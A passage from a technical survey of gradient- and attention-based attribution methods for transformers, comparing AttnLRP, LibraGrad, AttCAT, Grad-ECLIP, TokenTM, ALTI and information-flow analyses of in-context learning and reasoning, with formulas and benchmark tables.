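| The same, with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | .96 |

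On the language models, AttnLRP is clearly better than the version with fixed attention weights. The gap is widest on Mixtral, which uses extra softmax steps to choose which parts of the network process each token. On images, nearly all the improvement comes from the γ-rule, an older rule for linear layers that gives more weight to positive contributions and reduces noise. Adding this rule to Ali and colleagues' method raises the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's other rules add only 0.13.

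CheferCAM does surprisingly well for a method with no such corrections. It scored not far below AttnLRP on Wikipedia, and both methods scored .94 on another question-answering model, Flan-T5.

Relevance scores depend heavily on the exact rule used for the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues asked a model how high climbers got on Everest in 1922. AttnLRP's relevance scores stayed between −4 and 4. Two older rules, including the one in Transformer Attribution, produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. Those rules require all of the softmax's relevance to be passed on to its inputs, so an input of almost zero can receive a large share, and a later step then divides by that input.

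AttnLRP's rules are still in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies them to models that work with both text and images, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies them to forecasting models, as gradient times input with a modified gradient. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that all of these methods lose some of the relevance because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's place in the sequence.

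### Correcting the gradient for every method

LibraGrad treats the attention weights as constant in the backward pass, as Ali and colleagues do, and extends the idea to the rest of the network. It also treats the nonlinear factor in activation functions as constant. Where a feed-forward layer multiplies two branches together, each branch gets half of its usual gradient so that their product isn't counted twice. With these changes, gradient times input adds up exactly to the output if we include the scores of the bias terms. On the seven vision models, the average error was 0.0, compared with 11.0 for the same method with ordinary gradients.

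The corrected gradients can replace the ordinary ones in any gradient-based method, including CheferCAM. Fixing the attention weights doesn't remove the attention gradient ∇A_ij = g_i · v_j, because that gradient depends only on what happens after the head. The correction just changes g_i. Mehri and colleagues compared both versions of several methods in a deletion test, removing the most relevant patches first. They subtract the area under the accuracy curve from 100, so higher is better:

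| Method | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| CheferCAM | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| AttCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |

FullGrad+ adds up gradient times input over all the layers, bias terms included. It doesn't use attention maps, and with corrected gradients it does better than CheferCAM, though CheferCAM's averages cover only six of the seven models because one has no classification token. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need special methods that mix attention with gradients.

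CheferCAM gained much less from the correction than the other methods did, possibly because it clips negative products, which may already remove many of the misleading negative scores that LayerNorm creates. The correction doesn't always help, although the paper claims that it helps "universally". On a set of X-rays, it lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6, and it made one version of Grad-CAM much worse at outlining objects in one of the models.

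An ablation with FullGrad+ on the model EVA2-S shows that the rules depend on each other:

| Backward pass | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 |
| Without the attention correction | 65.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm correction | 49.9 |
| Without either | 61.2 |
| Ordinary gradients throughout | 48.0 |

Correcting LayerNorm matters most, as it did in Ali and colleagues' tests. Treating the attention weights as constants without correcting LayerNorm is worse than correcting neither, so anyone who does the first should also correct LayerNorm.

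Published results differ on whether AttnLRP or CheferCAM performs better. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP far ahead on ViT-base, at 6.19 to 2.60, while Mehri and colleagues found CheferCAM far ahead, at 58.2 to 38.5. The two groups used different deletion tests, and AttnLRP needs careful tuning of the γ-rule on vision transformers, which Achtibat and colleagues list as a limitation. Neither group tested whether that explains the different rankings.

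## Adding token vectors to attention and gradients

With corrected gradients, AttCAT overtook CheferCAM on vision models. The main difference between the two is that CheferCAM multiplies the gradient by an attention weight, while AttCAT multiplies it by the token's whole vector and applies the attention weight afterwards.

Gradient-weighted attention already accounts for the usual reason to use token vectors, which is that a large weight on a short vector moves little information. It does not account for the vector that each token carries forward through the residual connection. CheferCAM represents this vector by a 1 on the diagonal, the same for every token in every layer.

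### AttCAT

Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, published their method in 2022. It works as follows:

1. At each layer, take the vector h_i that token i has on leaving the layer, and multiply it entry by entry by the gradient of the class score with respect to h_i.
2. Multiply the result by the token's attention weights α_i, and average over the heads.
3. Add up the layers, without clipping.

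AttCAT_i = Σ_layers mean over heads of α_i (∇h_i ⊙ h_i)

The first step is gradient times input, applied to a layer's output instead of the network's input. It estimates how far the score would fall if the token's vector at that layer were zero. The second step is harder to interpret. Its gradient is the same for every head, so averaging over the heads only averages the attention weights, and a head that doesn't affect the output counts as much as one that does. Also, h_i is the vector that comes out of the layer, whereas the layer's attention weights multiply the vectors that go in. AttCAT's product therefore doesn't estimate what any single message contributes.

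Qiang and colleagues add the layers because they found that multiplying them destroys the signal. They give the example "i do not like this movie", which BERT classifies as negative:

| Layer | "i" | "do" | "not" | "like" | "this" | "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 8 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
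| 11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum of all 12 | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

The sum gives "not" most of the credit for the negative verdict and counts "like" against it. Multiplying the same scores across layers, as rollout does, leaves every word with a score near zero. *AttCAT* attributes this to token vectors becoming more alike in deeper layers, which makes the scores there small and nearly uniform. Multiplying by them obscures the scores from earlier layers.

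The last row has a simpler explanation. Only the final vector of [CLS] affects the classification, so every other token's gradient in layer 12 is exactly zero. A product that includes an all-zero layer is zero, unless the method adds the identity matrix as CheferCAM does. Adding is still safer than multiplying for scores like these, but the zeros in layer 12 aren't evidence that the token vectors have become alike.

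The table compares AOPC on BERT with the highest-ranked words removed first (higher is better). CAT is AttCAT without the attention weights.

| Dataset | Grad-SAM | Transformer Attribution | CAT | AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .351 | .354 | .352 | .371 |
| QQP | .143 | .145 | .134 | .139 |
| MNLI | .159 | .130 | .157 | .164 |
| Amazon | .346 | .415 | .409 | .457 |
| Yelp | .439 | .434 | .421 | .473 |
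| IMDB | .310 | .421 | .406 | .528 |

AttCAT ranks first on every dataset except QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions. All eight methods scored between .134 and .145 on QQP, so the loss means little. The attention weights help on every dataset, even though their role in the formula is odd, and on IMDB they account for .122 of AttCAT's score. The IMDB result may not be robust, because AttCAT scored only .371 when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran it on their own BERT classifier for IMDB.

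Qiang and colleagues also used Kendall's τ to check whether the rankings differ between classes. On SST-2, the average τ was 0.018 for AttCAT and 0.336 for Transformer Attribution. They count a lower value as better, but random scores would also give a τ near zero, so this test can show that a method responds to the class, but not that it responds correctly.

AttCAT did badly on images until Mehri and colleagues corrected the gradients. In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran it on a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs. The area under the accuracy curve was 31.71 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 32.34 when the least relevant were removed first, so the ranking contained almost no information. CheferCAM scored 15.88 and 57.53 on the same tests. Because the correction helped AttCAT greatly, much of the problem probably comes from the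 gradients rather than the use of token vectors.

### From Grad-CAM to attention layers

AttCAT borrows its first step from Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks. These networks represent a picture as a stack of *feature maps*, grids of numbers that each record where some pattern, such as stripes, appears. Grad-CAM gives each feature map F_k a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over all positions in the map, and adds up the weighted maps:

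w_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂F_k

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k w_k F_k)

If stripes raise the score for "zebra", the stripe map gets a large weight and the heatmap lights up wherever there are stripes.

Treating the entries of a transformer's patch vectors as feature maps works poorly. In the last layer, the gradients for the patches are zero for the same reason as in BERT, so people usually go back one layer. Averaging the gradients across patches is also a problem there, because each patch affects the classification token through attention, which differs from patch to patch. *Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) tested ordinary Grad-CAM on ViT-base. The area between its two deletion curves was 0.069, compared with 0.340 for Transformer Attribution (higher is better).

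Attention Guided CAM, or AGCAM, and Grad-ECLIP start from the classification token's attention instead. Grad-ECLIP, which dates from 2024, explains CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, take the gradient w of this matching score with respect to the classification token's attention output, and give patch j the score

H_j = max(0, λ_j (w · v_j))

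They describe w as the importance of each channel (each entry of the vector) and λ_j as the importance of each position. But w is the classification token's g_i from earlier sections. If λ_j were the attention weight, H_j would equal the clipped gradient-weighted attention in that token's row.

The new part is λ_j. Softmax concentrates CLIP's attention on very few patches, and maps made with softmax weights looked much like raw attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescale the query-key scores from before the softmax to between 0 and 1. AGCAM passes each score separately through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, multiplies the result by the clipped attention gradient, and sums the products over all heads and layers. Its gradient passes back through the residual connections and feed-forward networks but not through later attention, so it leaves out indirect routes from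 one patch to another.

For three tokens with query-key scores of 6, 4 and 0, the choices give very different weights:

| Score | Softmax (the model's own) | Rescaled to 0–1 (Grad-ECLIP) | Sigmoid (AGCAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.5 |

The softer weights reveal patches that resemble the most attended one, but they also credit information that the model barely used. The middle token's message reaches the output with a weight of 0.12, not 0.67 or 0.98. Rescaling to 0–1 also hides how focused the attention is. With scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the model would spread its attention fairly evenly (0.42, 0.35 and 0.23), but Grad-ECLIP's weights would still be 1, 0.67 and 0.

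Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, removing or restoring up to half of the pixels:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| CheferCAM | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| Grad-ECLIP, λ = 1 | 0.254 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |

Setting λ to 1 for every patch removes the attention weights, as in LeGrad, and most of the advantage over CheferCAM remains. The softened weights matter more when the text is a full caption. When the task was to find the right picture for a caption, insertion minus deletion was 0.033 with the softened weights and 0.001 without them.

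The best number of layers also differed greatly between pictures and captions. On pictures, the last layer alone did best, and using eight layers lowered insertion minus deletion from 0.033 to −0.183. On captions, the last eight layers gave 0.030, compared with −0.006 for the last layer alone.

Grad-ECLIP computes its maps from a slightly altered version of CLIP, in which a single head over all the channels replaces the attention layer's multiple heads. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted parts of the surroundings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the separate heads encode context. If so, the cleaner single-head maps leave out information that the original model uses.

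In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would prefer. They were right 67.6 per cent of the time without the maps and 80.0 per cent with them. But everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

AGCAM's results depend heavily on the test. Leem and Seo turned the heatmaps into boxes around the object by keeping everything above half of the maximum. AGCAM's boxes overlapped the true ones by 52.1 per cent, compared with 20.3 for Transformer Attribution, an older method. Transformer Attribution's maps were more precise (91.1 per cent to 83.0) but covered only 21.8 per cent of the object, compared with 62.8 for AGCAM. Sigmoid weights spread a map out, which helps it pass a fixed threshold. In the deletion tests, which use only the ranking, the area between the curves was 0.369 for AGCAM and 0.340 for Transformer Attribution.

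### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapt Grad-ECLIP to language models that write text. The result, Grad-ELLM, explains one generated token at a time. The target output is the logit l_t of the token generated at step t, and o_t is the attention output at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. At layer k, input token i gets the score

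w⁽ᵏ⁾ = ∂l_t / ∂o_t⁽ᵏ⁾

H_i⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, λ_i⁽ᵏ⁾ (w⁽ᵏ⁾ · v_i⁽ᵏ⁾))

As in Grad-ECLIP, λ_i is a query-key score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The method combines the scores from a chosen number of layers, normalises them, and repeats the calculation for the next generated token. In one long negative review, it marked the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or the words near it.

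In the main tests, Huang and Chan blanked out token vectors at random, with probabilities based on the scores. The expected number of blanked-out tokens was the same for each method. The removal test mostly blanks out high-scoring tokens, and the retention test mostly keeps them. The figures are averages over five datasets, and higher is better in both tests.

| Model | Test | Grad-ELLM | Best other method | Random scores |
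|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Removal | .919 | .887 | .779 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Removal | .520 | .517 | .499 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Removal | .420 | .416 | .377 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Retention | .487 | .505 | .427 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Retention | .454 | .467 | .365 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Retention | .593 | .619 | .510 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest average in every removal test, but the lead is fragile. On the smaller Llama model, it comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and the next-best method 2.228. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores about .55, behind the last layer's plain attention weights at .57. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers for each model and dataset. They tried several and kept the one that scored best on the same kind of test, while the competing methods mostly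 ran with default settings.

Grad-ELLM did less well on ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore whole tokens in ranked order and measure how often the model's answer flips. Plain attention did better on average in both tests and on both of the smaller models. On Llama, using the real softmax weights instead of the softened ones improved Grad-ELLM's deletion score from .269 to .284 (higher is better) and its insertion score from .175 to .158 (lower is better). The softening that helped CLIP's heatmaps therefore seems to make the ranking of words worse. Huang and Chan acknowledge that dense scores are at a disadvantage when the order of a few top tokens decides the result.

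The method has a clearer advantage in speed. With the smaller Llama model, it took 0.32 seconds on an IMDB review, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45.2 seconds for a method that blanks out each token in turn.

### Measuring how a layer changes a token

TokenTM, the method in *Token Transformation Matters*, keeps CheferCAM's gradient-weighted maps and its multiplication through the layers. It adds a factor for what happens to each token's vector. Within a head, the value matrix and the output matrix together turn a token's vector e_j into a transformed vector ẽ_j, which the attention weights then distribute. TokenTM multiplies column j of the attention map by

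W_j = (length of ẽ_j / length of e_j) × exp(cos_j) / Σ_k exp(cos_k)

Here cos_j is the cosine of the angle between e_j and ẽ_j, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A token counts for more if the layer lengthens its vector and roughly preserves its direction. TokenTM treats the feed-forward part as a layer in which each token attends only to itself, so this part also gets a matrix, I + W. CheferCAM has no matrix for the feed-forward part. TokenTM also starts the chain of matrices from the lengths of the input vectors instead of from ones.

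The factor for length partly repeats what the gradient already contains. If ẽ_j doubles and everything after the head stays the same, the attention gradient and the length ratio both double, so the score quadruples although the message has only doubled. The factor for direction is harder to defend. Whether a message raises the target output depends on its angle to g_i, not its angle to the token's old vector, and a head may be most useful when it turns a vector in a new direction.

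The direction factor also has to sum to one over all tokens, so it averages about 0.005 across ViT-base's 197 tokens. In the formula as written, the identity matrix therefore dominates at each layer, and multiplying the layers gives nearly the same ranking as adding them.

Wu and colleagues tested each part separately on ViT-base. With both factors left out, the method is essentially CheferCAM.

| Version | Overlap with outlines | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
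|---|---|---|---|
| No combination of layers | 33.42 | 31.95 | 44.92 |
| Layers combined | 58.34 | 16.98 | 55.25 |
| With length ratio | 59.59 | 16.28 | 55.03 |
| With length ratio and direction | 60.29 | 16.18 | 55.42 |

Combining the layers accounts for 93 per cent of the improvement in overlap and 95 per cent of the improvement in the deletion test. The two new factors together add 1.95 points of overlap, and the direction factor adds only 0.10 points in the deletion test. On another vision transformer, TokenTM's lead over CheferCAM on ImageNet was similarly small (15.75 to 15.88 with the most relevant pixels removed first). Its lead was clearer on the small pictures of CIFAR-100 (16.07 to 17.52).

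### Tracing vectors without gradients

ALTI uses the token vectors without any gradient. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the fact that a token's vector after the attention part, including the residual connection and LayerNorm, is a sum of one vector per input token, plus some constant terms:

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constants

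T_i(x_j) combines everything token i receives from token j through all the heads, and T_i(x_i) also includes the token's own vector from the residual connection. The split is exact for a given input if we treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. If two heads contribute opposite vectors from the same token, they cancel in T_i(x_j), whereas an average of attention maps would count both.

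Earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues measured each contribution by the vector's length. ALTI measures how close the vector is to the sum instead, using the Manhattan distance (the absolute differences between the entries, added up):

c_ij ∝ max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖)

The contributions to each token are then rescaled to sum to one. Suppose four tokens send the vectors below, which add up to (4, 1). The size of the sum, measured the same way, is 5.

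| Token | Vector | Ordinary length | Distance from the sum | ALTI contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| b | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| c | (0, 5) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| d | (0, −5) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Measuring importance by vector length ranks c and d highest, although they cancel each other out. ALTI assigns no contribution to either. This reasonably describes what makes up the final vector, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting one of them. Removing c alone would change the sum from (4, 1) to (4, −4).

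ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices through the layers, as rollout does with attention weights. On BERT and SST-2, removing the highest-ranked words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.317 with ALTI, 0.223 with integrated gradients and 0.074 with rollout. Using distance instead of length more than doubled the drop on SST-2, from 0.134 to 0.300, when both were Euclidean and nothing else differed. Ferrando and colleagues didn't compare ALTI with CheferCAM or other gradient-weighted attention methods, and their versions of gradient times input discard the sign.

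ALTI doesn't use gradients, so it avoids the problems of saturation and of the tiny gradients that a confident softmax produces. It also needs only one trace for all possible outputs. But because it leaves out the classifier, it gives the same map for "positive" and "negative" and can't show that a word counts against the prediction.

A later version, ALTI-Logit, brings in the target output at the last step. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use the fact that a language model's logit for a word is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector u for that word. Each message to the last position therefore adds T(x_j) · u to the logit, and this number can be negative. ALTI then supplies the share of each input token in x_j. In their example, the model is predicting "time" after "once upon a". The vectors at two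 positions add 10 and 4 to the logit, and "upon" makes up half of one and a quarter of the other, so "upon" gets

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

To explain a choice between two words, one uses the difference between their vectors u.

The final step is specific to the target, but the shares are the same for every target. Suppose all 10 units come from the half of the vector that didn't originate with "upon". ALTI-Logit would still give "upon" 5 of them, because it divides the credit by how much of the vector each token supplied, regardless of which part affected the logit. A gradient carried back through the earlier layers might distinguish the two halves.

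*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out another gap, which is that ALTI-Logit does not trace contributions back through feed-forward layers. The token scores and feed-forward scores add up to the logit, apart from constant terms, but no input token gets credit for what the feed-forward layers contribute. For example, if a feed-forward layer detects a phrase and raises the logit, the scores of the phrase's tokens do not include that increase.

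Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit mostly on sentences where grammar determines the next word, such as a choice between "has" and "have". They checked how highly each method ranked the word that decides the choice. For a verb this is the subject, and for a choice between "horse" and "horses" it is the "that" or "those" before the noun. On GPT-2 and several other language models, ALTI-Logit generally did better than gradients, gradient times input and removing words one at a time. A version that skips the tracing and credits each position's vector to the token at that position did about equally well on most tasks. Tracing helped mainly when the deciding word was far from the predicted one. These scores assume that the model relies on the deciding word, which is likely but not certain when it answers correctly.

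## Mapping information flow between tokens in language models

ALTI-Logit and the other methods described so far give one score per input token. Researchers also use the product of attention weights and gradients to study how a model computes its answer. They analyze each layer separately to see which tokens pass information to which others, and how deep in the network this happens.

Much of this work follows *Label Words are Anchors*, in which Wang and colleagues studied *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without further training. A prompt might contain one film review followed by "Positive", another followed by "Negative", and then a new review for the model to label.

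### Label words as anchors

For each layer l, Wang and colleagues compute

I_l = |Σ_h A_h ⊙ ∂L/∂A_h|

where h runs over the heads and L is the loss. The entry I_l(i, j) rates the message from token j to token i. The absolute value comes after the sum over heads, so opposing heads can cancel, and a message that hurts the right answer counts as much as one that helps it. (Taking absolute values first gave similar results.) Loss gradients shrink as the model becomes confident, so the prompts it finds hard weigh most when one averages over many.

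They then average the entries over three groups of token pairs:

- from the text of an example to the label word that follows it
- from the label words to the final position, where the model predicts the answer
- all other pairs.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on four text classification datasets, with one example per class in the prompt. In the early layers, the average flow from text to label words was high and the average flow from label words to the final position was low. In the deep layers, the flow from label words to the final position dominated. They concluded that label words act as "anchors", which gather information from the examples in the early layers and pass it on in the deep layers.

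Part of this pattern would appear in any model of this kind, whatever it has learned. As with [CLS] in BERT, the last layer's attention gradients are zero in every row except the one for the final position. The average from text to label words is therefore exactly zero in that layer, and the average for "all other pairs" is close to zero because nearly all of those pairs lie in the zero rows.

A prompt of 100 tokens with label words at positions 40 and 80 has 4,950 pairs of a token and an earlier token, and 4,830 of them fall into the "other" group. If the final position gets equally important messages from all 99 earlier tokens, only 97 of the other pairs have a score above zero in the last layer. The average for label words is then about 50 times the average for other pairs, even though the label words matter no more than the other earlier tokens. It would be fairer to compare the label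 words with the other tokens in the final position's row.

### Blocking the flow

Wang and colleagues tested the first half of their account by zeroing the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens, in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J. This prevented the label words from taking in anything from the examples at those layers. They then measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most likely next words overlapped with the original five.

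Blocking the label words in the first five layers strongly changed the predictions. Blocking them in the last five layers, or blocking random non-label words, had little effect.

This check matters more than the map. Each entry in the map is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing one message while everything else stays fixed. The blocking test removes many messages at once and measures the model's resulting behavior, including any compensation in later layers. It doesn't use gradients, so its results could have contradicted the map. The comparison with random words has no built-in bias towards labels, because in the first five layers every token still has many layers left to pass on the information it has gathered.

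The result for the last five layers is weaker evidence. Blocking a label word in the last layer can't change the prediction in any model, and blocking it one layer earlier leaves only one layer to carry the difference to the final position.

The evidence for the second half of the account, that the final position draws information from the label words in deep layers, is more correlational. Wang and colleagues measured how well the final position's attention to each label word predicted which label the model would choose. In the deep layers, the AUROC approached 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. This test used attention weights alone and involved no intervention in the model.

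A practical application partly supports this. Wang and colleagues replaced the examples in the prompt with the stored vectors of their label words and formatting (the fixed wording that every example shares). The model ran 1.8 times as fast and did only slightly worse, so these vectors together must contain most of what it needs from the examples. The label words' vectors alone weren't enough. In another application, they trained a multiplier for the attention to each label word, which raised accuracy by 16.7 per cent on average. But the training used four extra labelled examples per class, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

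### What the label words carry

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed up on this work in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, applying the same score to LLaMA-7B. The paper appeared in July 2026 as *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. Earlier researchers had found that a model encodes a task in a single *task vector* at the final position. Copying this vector into a run without examples makes the model do the task.

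Those researchers had used tasks that a single example can define, such as naming a country's capital. Zheng and colleagues added tasks that need several examples. In one, the model has to answer 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. A single example raised accuracy on the capitals task from 0 to 70 per cent, while the model needed more than seven examples to exceed 80 per cent on the string task.

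The maps looked much the same for both tasks. In layer 14, the highest scores were for messages from the answers in the examples to the final position. *Patching*, or copying vectors between runs, showed how the tasks differed. Patching the task vector into a prompt without examples worked for capitals but left accuracy on the string task close to chance. Zheng and colleagues then took the vectors at all the answer positions and patched them into a prompt with different strings and random answers. In the middle layers, this restored much of the accuracy.

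The table gives accuracy on several tasks with two possible answers, where guessing scores about .50. The task vector here is an average over many prompts.

| Task | Real examples | Task vector | Vectors at all answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length, only letters a and b | .78 | .61 | .66 |
| String length, all letters | .72 | .56 | .63 |
| Is the digit 5 or more? | .64 | .62 | .60 |
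| Is y at least x? (8 examples) | .57 | .51 | .53 |
| Is y at least x? (16 examples) | .71 | .56 | .61 |

Zheng and colleagues write that the answer positions did better on all of these tasks, but the task vector did slightly better on digits. The answer positions recovered 43 to 71 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, so they evidently hold a good part of the rule, but perhaps not all of it.

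The follow-up keeps the basic account of label words but revises the idea that the model condenses the examples into one summary. Each answer position holds its own partial version of the rule, and the final position draws on all of them. For capitals, these partial versions seem to merge into a single task vector in later layers, but in the string task they don't. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* may explain why. It proposes that a task vector functions as a single example, so it would fail wherever one example can't define the rule.

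The answer positions also seem to store more than a copy of the example. When Zheng and colleagues erased string-length information from these vectors, accuracy fell in the early layers but barely changed in the middle layers, where patching works best.

### Grouping tokens into reasoning steps

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often thousands of tokens. A map of every pair is unreadable at that length. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, therefore average the scores over whole steps:

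1. For each generated token, compute the loss on that token and multiply its row of attention weights by their gradients. Take absolute values and average over the heads.
2. Rescale the row to sum to one.
3. Divide the text into the question, the thinking steps and the final summary, mostly by punctuation and line breaks. Average the scores for each pair of these blocks.

Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and found two patterns in GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the early layers, incorrect answers had most of their score inside the current step and its neighbours, and little on the question. They call this "shallow lock-in". In the deep layers, the summary's connection to the earlier thinking faded in all answers, but faster in the incorrect ones ("deep decay").

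Rescaling the rows stops uncertain tokens from dominating the average, but a comma that the model was sure of now counts as much as a decisive number. Rescaling also makes the scores depend on length. A token that spreads its score evenly over 1,000 earlier tokens gives each of them 0.001, while one that spreads it over 2,000 gives each 0.0005. If incorrect answers tend to be longer, some of their weak links to early steps may come from length alone.

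Xu and colleagues then built StepFlow, an intervention that changes the model's calculations as it writes. In the bottom quarter of the layers, it sets a minimum share of attention, at most 15 per cent, that must go to the question during the thinking and to the thinking during the summary. In the top quarter, it adds a small multiple of the average value vector of the step just finished to the first token of the next step. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B in per cent on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

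| Version | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Change in early layers only | 64.5 | 66.7 | 74.5 |
| Change in deep layers only | 64.0 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| Both | 69.2 | 70.3 | 79.5 |

StepFlow raised the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on two years of AIME problems from 63.8 to 70.6 per cent, using about 1.35 times as much computation. Sampling eight answers and taking a vote raised it to 70.2 per cent but used eight times as much.

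These gains are large, but they may not fully confirm the maps, and Xu and colleagues call the causal link "suggestive". Some details are consistent with the maps. When they placed the step boundaries at random, GPT-OSS-20B scored only 66.8 on GPQA-Diamond, so most of the improvement depends on real steps. About 72 per cent of the corrected AIME answers had originally failed because the model dropped a premise or lost an intermediate result. In one case it correctly derived the term 36 sin θ and then left it out of the sum.

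Other details are less convincing. Applying the changes to half of the layers instead of a quarter gave smaller gains, but this test only widened the two ranges and did not move them elsewhere. One worked example also contains a mistake. The original and "repaired" solutions to an astronomy question both arrive at a formula that equals about 0.83, yet the paper marks "about 0.75" as correct.

StepFlow doesn't use the score. Its change in the early layers works on plain attention weights, because computing gradients during generation would be too slow.

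### Attention as a stand-in for the score

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, had already made the same substitution. They justified it by comparing maps of attention weights with maps of the gradient-weighted score for a few correct and incorrect answers. Once they set attention to the first token to zero, the two kinds of map looked very similar.

The first token needs this special treatment because it is usually an *attention sink*, a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little content. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. It plays much the same role as [SEP] in BERT. Heads that mostly attend to it may do little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time and found that, in the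 deeper layers, removing a head tended to do less damage the more that head attended to the first token.

The formula for the attention gradient shows what else has to be true for the substitution to work. Since ∇A_ij = g_i · v_j, the scores in a row are proportional to the attention weights only if g_i · v_j has about the same size for every token. Suppose three tokens other than the first have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

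| Gradients | Scores | Same order as attention? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.24, 0.09 | Yes |
| 0.1, 1.2, 4 | 0.03, 0.24, 0.40 | No, reversed |

Attention sinks break the condition because their value vectors tend to be short, but tokens other than the first may break it too. The same attention weights also can't match the scores for two target outputs that depend on different tokens. Even a close match could be misleading, because adding an offset to the value vectors can produce one without changing the model's behaviour.

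Yan and colleagues argue that a high score often indicates a high attention weight, since the weight is one of the score's two factors. That's reasonable, but using attention as a substitute for the score requires the reverse, that high attention indicates a high score. The first token is a counterexample because it has high attention but a low score. Their evidence is also limited to a handful of pictures from layers they picked because the pattern was pronounced there. *TokenSeek* (2026) compared attention-based and gradient-based token scores on six texts and found that they disagreed consistently, with attention favouring early tokens and gradients favouring later ones. Attention sinks account for part of that gap, so this isn't a direct test. A direct test would compare the two rankings over many prompts with the first token left out, then block each ranking's top tokens to see which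 set has more effect.

Yan and colleagues tested an intervention based on attention alone. They had noticed that numbers from worked examples in the prompt sometimes wrongly carry over into the answer. In one case, the model reused "160" from an example about jars of coins. In the score maps, "160" strongly affected the output but had received little information from other tokens. Their method, FAI, identifies example tokens that attend mostly to themselves and stops the token being generated from attending to them. It never blocks attention to the first token.

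FAI raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the algebra problems of AQuA from 40.94 to 46.85 per cent, or 15 more correct answers out of 254. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, accuracy rose from 70.32 to 71.24 per cent, or 12 more correct answers out of 1,319, and the 70-billion-parameter version didn't improve. Blocking the examples completely also reduced the leaking, but it did a lot of damage on questions that the model normally gets right, whereas FAI did almost none. The attention rule therefore picks out tokens that the model can do without. It is still unknown whether the gradient-weighted score would pick the same ones.

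### Single hops and whole routes
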